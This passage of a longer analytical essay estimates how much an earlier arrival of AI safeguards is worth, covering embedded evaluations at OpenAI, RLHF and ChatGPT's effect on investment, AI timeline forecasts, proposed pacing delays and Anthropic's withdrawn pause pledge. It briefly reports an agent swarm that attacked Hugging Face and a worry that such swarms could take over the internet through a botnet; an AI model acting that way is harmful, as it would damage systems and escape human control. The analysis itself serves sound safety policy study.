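OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November and is narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo and the AI research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo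 from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but he did not think it met Altman's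 commitment.

As these terms show, the date of the second milestone depends heavily on what counts as a test. If a few weeks with a nearly finished model is enough, most leading developers had adopted outside testing by the end of 2024. If evaluators need the same access as an employee, one developer had provided it by November 2026, more than three and a half years after the GPT-4 results, so the lead can't yet be calculated. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) found that outside evaluation still relied on the goodwill of a few companies.

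The pledges came within two months of the Hugging Face disclosures, so the break-in probably affected their timing more than METR's work did. That work may still have affected how quickly Anthropic could keep its promise. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year and moved in 33 days after Amodei's essay. Without METR, Anthropic would have had to start with an evaluator it knew less well or give the widest access to a firm that was also its business partner.

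## Whether a few months matter

The middle estimates for RLHF, model cards and third-party evaluation are all 18 months or less. A six-month lead can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how the safeguard helps. Some safeguards prevent a little harm every day, some matter only when something goes badly wrong, some need years of practice before they work well, and some are useful mainly because they let people start on something else.

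### Harm avoided every month

The simplest case is a safeguard that prevents b harmful incidents a month from the day people start using it. As in the earlier examples, a lead of L months then gives:

gain = L × b

The actor of a filter that stops 30 frauds a month and arrives six months early gets credit for stopping 180.

The date still matters, because b grows as more people use AI. If use doubles every year and fraud grows at the same rate, a filter that stops 30 frauds a month in 2026 would have stopped fewer than four a month in 2023. Six months gained in 2023 would be worth an eighth as much as six months gained in 2026.

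Animal charities do the same multiplication with much longer leads. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Should we minimize the suffering felt next year* describes a hypothetical American campaign against cages for hens that starts in 1975 and takes ten years to win. With hindsight, it would have brought the change forward by about 30 years, so its value is 30 times the yearly improvement. A safeguard with a six-month lead needs a monthly benefit 60 times as large to match that, which is possible in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

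The multiplication doesn't require a forecast of how dangerous AI will become, so it is the easiest kind of estimate to defend. But it doesn't work for a catastrophe that happens once or not at all.

### A single dangerous date

For catastrophes, what counts is whether the safeguard is in place on the critical date C, when AI systems first become dangerous enough that its presence could decide the outcome. If C comes before T1, the safeguard is missing with or without the actor. If C comes after T0, it is there either way. The actor makes a difference only if C falls in between:

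gain = P(T1 ≤ C < T0) × R

R is how much the safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe if it is in use on the critical date. Suppose the chance that C arrives is 10% a year, the lead is six months, and R is two percentage points. The gain is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand of averting the catastrophe. Even a probability this small can be worth a lot. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the gain is 10,000 lives on average.

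Suppose a safeguard arrived in 2023 and would otherwise have arrived in 2024. Nobody had AI capable of a catastrophe in those years, so in hindsight the chance that C fell between the two dates is about zero, and so is the gain, even with a larger R. Someone deciding in 2022 whether to pay for the work couldn't have known this and might have put the chance at 1%. With the same R, that gives a gain of one in 5,000, so the work may have been a reasonable bet even though it turned out not to matter in this way.

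The critical date differs between safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote this in September 2026, so the dangerous period would begin between March and September 2027. A tool for restraining such swarms that arrived in March instead of September would be available throughout those months. But Amodei gave no probability, so it would be a mistake to treat the takeover as certain.

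### What recent forecasts imply

Forecasters seldom ask when a particular safeguard will become decisive. They ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and the analyst has to use those dates as a rough substitute. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, uses three levels:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
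- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental work and could automate all white-collar jobs.

The group's dates moved a lot during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guess was that AI sped them up by a factor of 2 at the time and would do so by a factor of 20 with an Automated Coder, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes about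 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The growth rate came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who the group acknowledges probably overestimate the speed-up.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. His median therefore moved at least a year earlier in three months. That shift is as long as most of the leads at issue.

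The table applies a six-month lead to these forecasts and to an invented sceptic's forecast. It assumes that R is two percentage points and that the lead falls within the period given.

| Forecast | Event | Assumed spread of dates | Chance that the event falls within the lead | Fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026, highest | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 65%, evenly to the end of 2027 | 29% | 0.6 |
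| AI Futures, November 2026, lowest | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35%, evenly to the end of 2027 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60%, evenly to January 2030 | 9% | 0.2 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 20%, evenly from 2030 to the end of 2034 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Invented sceptic | Critical date | 50%, evenly from 2027 to the end of 2049 | 1% | 0.02 |

The same six months are worth more than 20 times as much on the shortest timeline as on the longest. The even spread is a simplification. An AI that can do all white-collar work will probably come after one that can do AI research, so the November figures are too high for early 2027 and too low for the end of that year.

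None of these events is the critical date, because AI agents could do catastrophic damage before any of them, and an AI better than every expert might do none if its developer kept control of it. The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows it down by much. A law or an agreement between companies could delay all the events.

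The November dates deserve particular caution. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Its methods gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the biggest single influence was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But METR also thought the figure might underestimate the future pace if AI takes over more of the research.

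In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising, since the companies had been saying much the same. He points out that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that people should have believed the companies. Greenblatt's forecast also suggests that well-informed people can be badly wrong about the next twelve months, which is a reason not to plan around any one row of the table.

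### Safeguards that improve with practice

The calculation so far treats a safeguard as either present or absent. But a team that has tested models for three years should be better at it than one that started last month, so an early start may help on the critical date even if the safeguard would have existed by then anyway. Write q(a) for the quality of a safeguard after a years of use, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it removes all of the risk R. The gain is:

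gain = R × [q(C − T1) − q(C − T0)]

The result depends on the shape of q. Suppose q is the share of dangerous faults that a testing team finds. If the team learns quickly and then runs out of things to learn, q after a years might be 1 − e^(−a), which is 63% after one year and 95% after three. If the team learns slowly but steadily, q might rise by ten percentage points a year for ten years. The table shows how many more faults, in percentage points, the team finds with a six-month lead.

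| Time from T1 to the critical date | Quality levels off | Quality keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24 | 5 |
| 3 years | 3 | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 5 |

If quality levels off, the late starter catches up and the gain soon disappears, but if quality keeps rising, the late starter stays six months behind and the gain lasts. For third-party evaluation, the middle estimate is 11 months. If the critical date were in March 2027, the gain would be about three points with quality leveling off and nine with quality still rising.

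A standard form probably stops improving quickly, since a document template leaves little to improve. Testing may keep improving with practice because each new model can go wrong in new ways, but that also means practice on old models may go out of date. Amodei thinks there was little to learn in 2023, and compares trying to fix the alignment of that time's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, practice counts only from the date when models became good enough to learn from, and early and late starters begin at the same point on the learning curve.

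His argument applies better to some skills than to others. Working with almost any model can teach a team to hire testers, negotiate access and write up results. A late starter often has better tools, so it may learn faster than the early starter did, which reduces the gain further.

The formula for a single dangerous date is the special case in which q jumps from 0 to 1 on the first day. An analyst should use only one of the two formulas, because adding their results would count the same averted catastrophe twice. The steady monthly benefit is separate, so the analyst can add it to either result.

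### Work that can start sooner

An early safeguard can also make other things happen sooner. In the online discussion of lone discoveries mentioned earlier, one participant argued that this could make even a small lead worth a lot. Suppose science makes one important discovery a year, each discovery depends on the one before, and each is worth $1 billion a year. If someone makes the 2025 discovery in 2024, every later discovery also comes a year sooner. The world is then always one discovery ahead, which is worth an extra $1 billion every year for as long as the pattern lasts.

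This is correct if each discovery is the only thing holding up the next. It fails as soon as a step has to wait for something else. As with the research that built on RLHF, only the part of the lead that remains after the wait is usable. If the wait ends on date F, the step moves forward by:

shift = max(T0, F) − max(T1, F)

For example, an actor might publish a way of reading an AI system's plans in January 2027, six months before a rival would have. Building a monitoring tool on it takes a year, so the tool is ready in January 2028 instead of July 2028, keeping the full six-month lead. But testing the tool at scale requires a chip that goes on sale in April 2028, so the test starts only three months earlier than it would have. If the test takes a year, the results come in April 2029 instead of July 2029. A legislature that meets every January can't act on the results until 2030 in either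 case, so the law passes on the same day.

A fixed meeting date can also lengthen a lead. If the results had come in November 2029 instead of February 2030, those three months would have saved a year. An annual meeting has a one-in-four chance of falling within a given three-month period, so the average saving is a quarter of 12 months, or three months. Such deadlines therefore don't change the lead on average, although they usually eliminate the lead in an individual case. By contrast, a chip that everyone is waiting for can only reduce the lead.

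Follow-on work is the best reason to think that a lead in 2023 could still matter in 2027 or later. Suppose a field produces an important safeguard every two years, each depending on the last, and an actor has made the whole series arrive six months earlier. If the critical date is equally likely to fall at any point in the two-year cycle, the field has a one-in-four chance of having finished one more safeguard by then than it otherwise would have. If that safeguard removes two percentage points of risk, the expected gain is half a point. This is five times the gain in the first example of a single dangerous date, and it doesn't depend on how long ago the original lead was.

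Few AI safeguards seem to form such a strict series. Much of the research that Christiano hoped RLHF would start had to wait for larger models, as he later conceded. Embedded evaluation had to wait for companies to agree to it, which they did after a break-in rather than after an advance in testing. In both cases, most of the time gained by an earlier start was probably lost in waiting for something else.

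### Months measured in AI progress

AI changes more in a month in 2026 than it did in a month in 2020. One way to allow for this is to measure a lead against METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put very different models on one scale by combining three sets of tasks and timing people doing them. The tasks range from jobs that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.

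METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. In April 2026, AI Futures put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a six-month lead is a little under 0.9 doublings, and the tasks models can do become 1.8 times as long in that time. If it doubles every four months, the same lead is 1.5 doublings, and the tasks become 2.8 times as long.

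The difference matters if danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Suppose that level is six doublings away. Models would reach it in 42 months at the slower rate and in 24 months at the faster one, so six months is a seventh of the remaining time in the first case and a quarter in the second. People working on safeguards don't get more done in six months because models are improving faster, except where AI speeds up their work too.

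Anthropic's own benchmarks show a similar change. METR reported that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. At that rate, a six-month lead covers as much progress as about 11 months did previously. METR attributed the change to causes other than faster growth in computing power, mainly the use of AI in research. These figures cover one company and include models that the public can't use.

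Progress also comes in jumps. *over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, converts a rise in benchmark scores into about 2.9 doublings of the horizon in the two months since Claude Opus 4.6, which would take it from 12 hours to 87. Nobody measured the 87 hours directly, and progress over two months between releases is weak evidence of the pace in the months that follow. Still, a safeguard that arrived just before such a jump would have gained far more than one that arrived just after it, even with the same lead in days.

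The horizon is a poor guide to danger in other respects. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80%, it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A hacker can try again after a failure, so the 50% figure may be the relevant one for hacking, but a long plan that collapses after a single mistake requires much greater reliability.

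It is also unknown how many doublings are left. AI Futures used to rely on the horizon alone to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. In August it added other methods, partly because it was unclear what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Counting doublings makes leads from different years comparable, but it doesn't give the critical date, and without that date a lead of 1.5 doublings could be decisive or irrelevant.

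### Delaying the danger instead

An actor can gain the same six months by making the dangerous AI arrive later. Amodei argued for such a delay in September 2026 because he thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted developers to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

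For a single safeguard, moving T1 six months earlier gains as much time as moving C six months later. But delaying C helps every safeguard that people are still working on. If there are 20 of them, a four-week delay gains 80 weeks in total, compared with 52 weeks from bringing one safeguard forward by a year. A delay also postpones the benefits of AI, which Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases. And some safeguards bring C closer by making AI more useful, which offsets part of the time they gain.

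Delays turn out to be hard to get. At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time each measure would gain:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
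|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from AI Futures' model, with a wide range on either side, and they apply only if companies keep up the waiting period until those levels arrive. Lifland also considered a six-week delay to one large training run while other research continued. The estimated gain in the model was only two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low. Most of the six weeks is lost because other things were also holding up progress, just as a lead can be lost in a chain of follow-on work.

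Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated the gain more simply. If Anthropic can no longer stop the models after six more generations, and progress halts for 14 days each time, the gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considered these assumptions generous and the result hopelessly inadequate, since Anthropic could also stop altogether. Lifland's figure is much lower, partly because research would in practice continue with the previous model during the 14 days.

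Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how much time would be enough. Amodei believes a year or two could make a large difference. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei's target is sensible if improvements in safeguards level off within a couple of years. If the hard problems take a decade, an extra year may help a little but would leave most of the work undone. Nobody has the data to say which is right. The leads for single safeguards and the delays companies have promised so far are short by either standard.

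### Hastening common work or doing neglected work

Someone who wants to gain time can help with a safeguard that others will soon produce, or start on one that nobody is working on. The neglected safeguard usually has a much longer lead time. Charity Entrepreneurship used a simple simulation of animal charities to test whether that makes it the better choice.

In the simulation, farming animals for food ends in ten years, and until then charities can campaign for ten reforms. Each reform has a random benefit between −100 and 1,000, with negative values included because some reforms may turn out to harm animals. Once a charity wins a reform, it lasts until farming ends. One charity is already at work. A newcomer can choose the reform with the largest benefit, even if the other charity is about to win it, or the reform with the largest benefit multiplied by lead time.

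When the existing charity chose at random, the newcomer did better choosing by lead time in about 60% of 30 runs and better choosing the largest benefit in about 17%, with the two tied in the rest. But when the existing charity always chose the largest benefit, in every run the newcomer did best by doing the same.

This seems odd at first, because a newcomer that does what the other charity was about to do brings that reform forward by almost no time. A smaller, invented example shows where the gain comes from. Three safeguards would prevent 100, 90 and 80 incidents a year. An organisation can finish one each January, and the total is the number of incidents prevented over three years.

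| Choice of the newcomer | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|
| No newcomer | 560 |
| Starts with the safeguard worth 80, which has the longest lead | 720 |
| Starts with the safeguard worth 100, which has no lead | 730 |

When the newcomer takes the largest safeguard, the existing organisation moves straight on to the next two and finishes each a year sooner. All of the newcomer's contribution comes from freeing the existing organisation to work on those. Charity Entrepreneurship makes the same point about the 1975 campaign. Besides 30 years without cages, the campaign might have gained ten years on reforms for fish and for chickens raised for meat, because campaigners would have moved on to them sooner. An analyst who calculates the lead time for one safeguard at a time will miss these gains on later work.

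The effect depends on whether the others move on to different safeguards. If somebody else publishes the test a company was working on, the company may move its engineers to another safeguard or to a new product. The newcomer could also slow other projects by hiring away staff they needed.

The simulation assumes that the newcomer knows the value of every reform and when the other charity will get to it. It was run only thirty times, although chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as 60% to 17%. It also spreads the values evenly, whereas Charity Entrepreneurship thinks that in reality a few reforms are worth far more than the rest. Charity Entrepreneurship does not know how well the existing charity has to choose before copying it becomes the better plan. AI developers fall between the two versions, because they choose partly for safety and partly for what helps sell a product. They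 are likely to produce a commercially useful safeguard such as RLHF without much help, and less likely to produce one that only reveals their own faults.

The critical date can change which safeguard is better to fund. Suppose a funder can bring a common safeguard forward from July 2027 to January 2027, or a neglected one from January 2033 to January 2029. The two cost the same and remove the same amount of risk. If the critical date is equally likely to fall at any time in the ten years from January 2027, it has a 5% chance of falling within the six months gained on the common safeguard and a 40% chance of falling within the four years gained on the neglected one.

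Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the critical date falls in 2027, with the remaining probability spread over the following 20 years. The common safeguard's six months then have a 25% chance of containing the critical date. The neglected safeguard's four years have only a 10% chance, because there is a 50% chance that the date comes before that safeguard is ready. A funder who is unsure which of the two forecasts is right should pay for the common safeguard only if this one seems more than 70% likely to be right.

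## What earlier arrival can cost, and whether it lasts

Work that produces a safeguard earlier can also make dangerous AI arrive earlier. RLHF made language models better behaved and therefore easier to sell. AI companies spend much of the money they earn and raise on building stronger models.

### Subtracting the speed-up

The net lead is the safeguard's lead time minus how much earlier the same work made dangerous AI arrive. Suppose a company's research produces a safeguard in January 2026 that would otherwise have come in January 2027. The research also makes AI more profitable, so dangerous systems arrive in November 2028 instead of January 2029. People then have the safeguard for 34 months before dangerous systems arrive, instead of the 24 months they would have had without the research, so the net lead is 12 − 2 = 10 months.

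This subtraction covers only one safeguard, but a speed-up, like a delay, affects all of them. If people are working on 20 others, those lose two months each, or 40 in total, against the ten gained on the first. If a month is worth the same for every safeguard, there is a net gain only when the speed-up is shorter than 12/21 of a month, or about 17 days.

The net lead is also misleading when the safeguard is as effective on its first day as it is later and would have been ready before the critical date anyway. The ten extra months then bring no benefit, but the other safeguards are still delayed by two months.

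Some lost months can also matter more than others. Christiano argued that speeding up AI by a week in 2018 did little harm, because hardly anyone was doing anything that week to reduce the risk. This is right if the speed-up only shortened the early years. But if it also attracted money that shortens the last years before AI becomes dangerous, the lost weeks come from the period when the most people are working on safeguards and have the most informative models to study.

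### How far RLHF and ChatGPT sped up AI

In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about how much his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language models as well as RLHF, had accelerated AI. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated it most, but not the top ten, and guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, which fits his conclusion that he brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He expected such effects to be small because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it.

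Habryka's estimate began with ChatGPT, which he thought had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. When Christiano found this implausible, Habryka explained how it could fit into the total:

| Step | Habryka's guess |
|---|---|
| All investment in AI in 2023 | $200–500 billion |
| Variation from year to year, about half of the total | $100–250 billion |
| Variation due to how well products do, about half of that | $50–125 billion |
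| ChatGPT's contribution | $10 billion, or 8–20% of the line above |

Christiano had objected that many other things influenced investment, such as Google's decisions and OpenAI's existence, and that giving each of them this much credit would add up to far more than the whole. He later pointed out that his objection was flawed because independent influences partly cancel out. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, together they typically shift it by about $100 billion, not $1,000 billion.

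Once he knew how broadly Habryka was counting, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most mental work, by one to two weeks, and that a one-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. If progress were exactly proportional to money, 2–5% more in one year would add between one and two and a half weeks of progress, so he was assuming that extra money speeds up progress less than proportionally. Overall, he thought that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

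Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into the pursuit of AGI, which would make it three to five times as effective as the average dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka raised his estimate further because new investment tends to attract more investment, and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

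Neither calculation explicitly accounts for what would have happened without ChatGPT, although Christiano called this "a huge correction term". He thought that by the release of GPT-4, three and a half months after ChatGPT, people would have noticed how good language models had become anyway. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have had the same effect, the extra investment is only three and a half months' worth, or about $2.9 billion. But most people first used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and without a popular chatbot GPT-4 might have attracted less attention.

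The inputs are also uncertain. Another participant in the discussion thought Habryka's total was much too high. He calculated that a large technology company investing $50 billion in AI in one year would be paying for about 55,000 people, when such companies each employed only 100,000 to 200,000. He suggested about $50 billion for all the big companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would make ChatGPT's $10 billion nearly 7% of the total. Habryka raised his own estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had reached about 100 million monthly users within two months. The most important step is converting dollars into weeks of progress, and neither man had data on how many weeks a billion dollars buys.

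How much of ChatGPT's effect to attribute to RLHF depends on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Habryka said at least half, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good examples would have had nearly the same effect, which would put RLHF's share close to zero. The middle estimate of the lead time for an RLHF assistant in wide public use was 12 months, so the net lead is 10 to 11 months if RLHF's share was four to eight weeks, and almost the full 12 on Christiano's view. But even four weeks is longer than the 17 days that would cancel the gain in the example with 20 other safeguards.

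The lead time and the speed-up are also linked, because both depend on how hard RLHF was to replace. The harder it was to replace, the earlier its developers made it arrive and the more they contributed to ChatGPT's success. An advocate who combines Habryka's long lead with Christiano's small speed-up, or a critic who combines a short lead with a large speed-up, needs a reason for treating the two differently.

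Habryka also worried that ChatGPT had brought Google and Microsoft into direct competition and might have made AI harder to regulate, effects that can't be measured in weeks. Another participant replied that large companies often support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### Would holding RLHF back have helped?

Christiano gave another reason not to reject RLHF on the grounds that it speeds up AI. Without RLHF, he thought, people would underestimate AI for longer and spend less on it. When they noticed what it could do, they would increase spending quickly from a low base, and AI would advance more abruptly. He called this stored-up progress an "overhang". He would rather see the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion can't easily multiply that by ten.

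He also believed that most useful safety work will happen once researchers have models that are close to dangerous, since only those will show the failures that matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that with RLHF, models become good enough to study in January 2025 and dangerous in January 2028. Holding RLHF back delays the first date by a year, but later spending makes up most of the delay, so dangerous models arrive in April 2028. That is three months later, but researchers have only 27 months to study informative models before then, instead of 36.

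If nobody catches up, both dates move back by a year, researchers still get their 36 months, and everyone else has an extra year to prepare. Christiano thought catching up would cancel most of the benefit of a delay, but he had no figures for how much.

One participant objected that people could hold AI back now and also decide not to rush later. This is a fair point, because catching up depends on what companies and governments choose. Physical limits also slow it, since factories for advanced chips take years to build and a company that starts spending late can't buy chips that nobody has made. The argument that AI would catch up after a delay is therefore more convincing for a method like RLHF, which a company can copy from a paper within months, than for slowing the construction of data centres.

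### Safety work in a company that builds AI

The same trade-off applies to AI companies that say they exist to make AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic gets competitors to adopt good practices by adopting them first. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

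In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore pushes others to build superintelligence sooner as well as more safely. He considers this a bad deal because he thinks even the best current practices fall far short. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly, so the case for leading depends on how much influence the lead adds.

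Sometimes a company can avoid the speed-up by accepting a weaker safeguard, as Anthropic did when it withheld evidence from METR's published report, partly to avoid helping other companies go faster. A company can also try to offset part of the speed-up by delaying its own models. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. This should increase the net lead, since safeguards get more people and the next model gets fewer. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that such a delay postpones the automation of AI research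 by only two or three days. At that rate, making up for an eight-week speed-up would take about 20 such delays.

### A pledge that lasted 29 months

Measuring credit as lead time assumes that a safeguard stays in place once it arrives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of this assumption because Anthropic kept part of the policy and withdrew another part.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It specified which protections the company would need once its models had certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the protections fall behind.

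OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged both. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Some of them would probably have published something similar anyway, because the British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

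Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The company also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could provide some of the later protections alone. Williams and Freund add that the threat of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

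| Part of the policy | Start | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to pause if protections are not ready | September 2023 | Applies only in limited cases |
| Stronger protections against weapons misuse | May 2025 | Still in place |
| Future protection against theft by most states | Not yet in place | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Risk reports every three to six months | February 2026 | New requirement |

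Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither condition covers a competitor that is close behind and less careful, which is the situation that led to the change.

If a safeguard is later withdrawn, the time gained is the number of months it was in force minus the number of months an equivalent would have been in force without the actor, both counted up to the same horizon. The pledge was in force for 29 months. Over a five-year horizon, a lasting pledge would have been in force for 60 months, so the withdrawal cut 31 months from its time in force. The table shows the time gained in three invented histories without Anthropic's pledge.

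| Equivalent pledge by another company | Gain if Anthropic's had lasted | Gain after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | 29 months |
| September 2024 to February 2026 | 43 months | 12 months |
| September 2024 to September 2028 | 12 months | −19 months |

Of the two rows with a substitute, the middle one seems more realistic, since another company would have faced the same competition and might well have withdrawn its pledge too. The last row would apply if the substitute had been harder to abandon, perhaps because a government had made it a condition of a contract.

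Even 29 months may overstate how long the pledge lasted. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". According to Williams and Freund, the second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That version took effect in October 2024, so the stricter pledge lasted about 13 months.

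The pledge had also been withdrawn by the time it was most likely to matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, more than eight months after the withdrawal, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI, based on the models it expected to build. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain, so the old policy might not yet have required a pause. A pledge to pause can prevent a catastrophe only if it is in force on the critical date, and this one ended while the models were probably still too weak to need it.

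Anthropic has since slowed down without a general pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed its next training run. This was consistent with version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, in which Anthropic (2026) made clear that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, the company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

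These pauses show that some restraint survived the withdrawal, but they are a weak substitute for a pledge, which is meant to make a company stop when it would rather continue. How much was lost through the withdrawal depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its word. Williams and Freund already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not follow. They were more worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If five companies each dropped a useful commitment two years sooner because of it, another ten developer-years would be lost.

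The parts of Anthropic's policy that lasted were those it could carry out alone at a reasonable cost or that governments adopted. California, New York and the European Union now expect large developers to publish a safety framework, so Anthropic can't end that practice by revising its own policy. The pledge to pause had no such support. Anthropic could drop it with its board's approval after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, whereas narrowly passed referendums often stay in force for decades.

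### Weak standards and unsafe tests

A weak early safeguard can keep out a better one, as in the example of the two privacy tests. Suppose the early version arrives L years before a better rival would have, does a fraction w of the good the rival would have done, and then keeps the rival out for D years. It gains w × L and loses (1 − w) × D, so it does net harm once D exceeds wL/(1 − w). With a one-year lead, a version half as good does net harm if it blocks the rival for more than a year, and a version 80% as good does net harm if it blocks the rival for more than four years.

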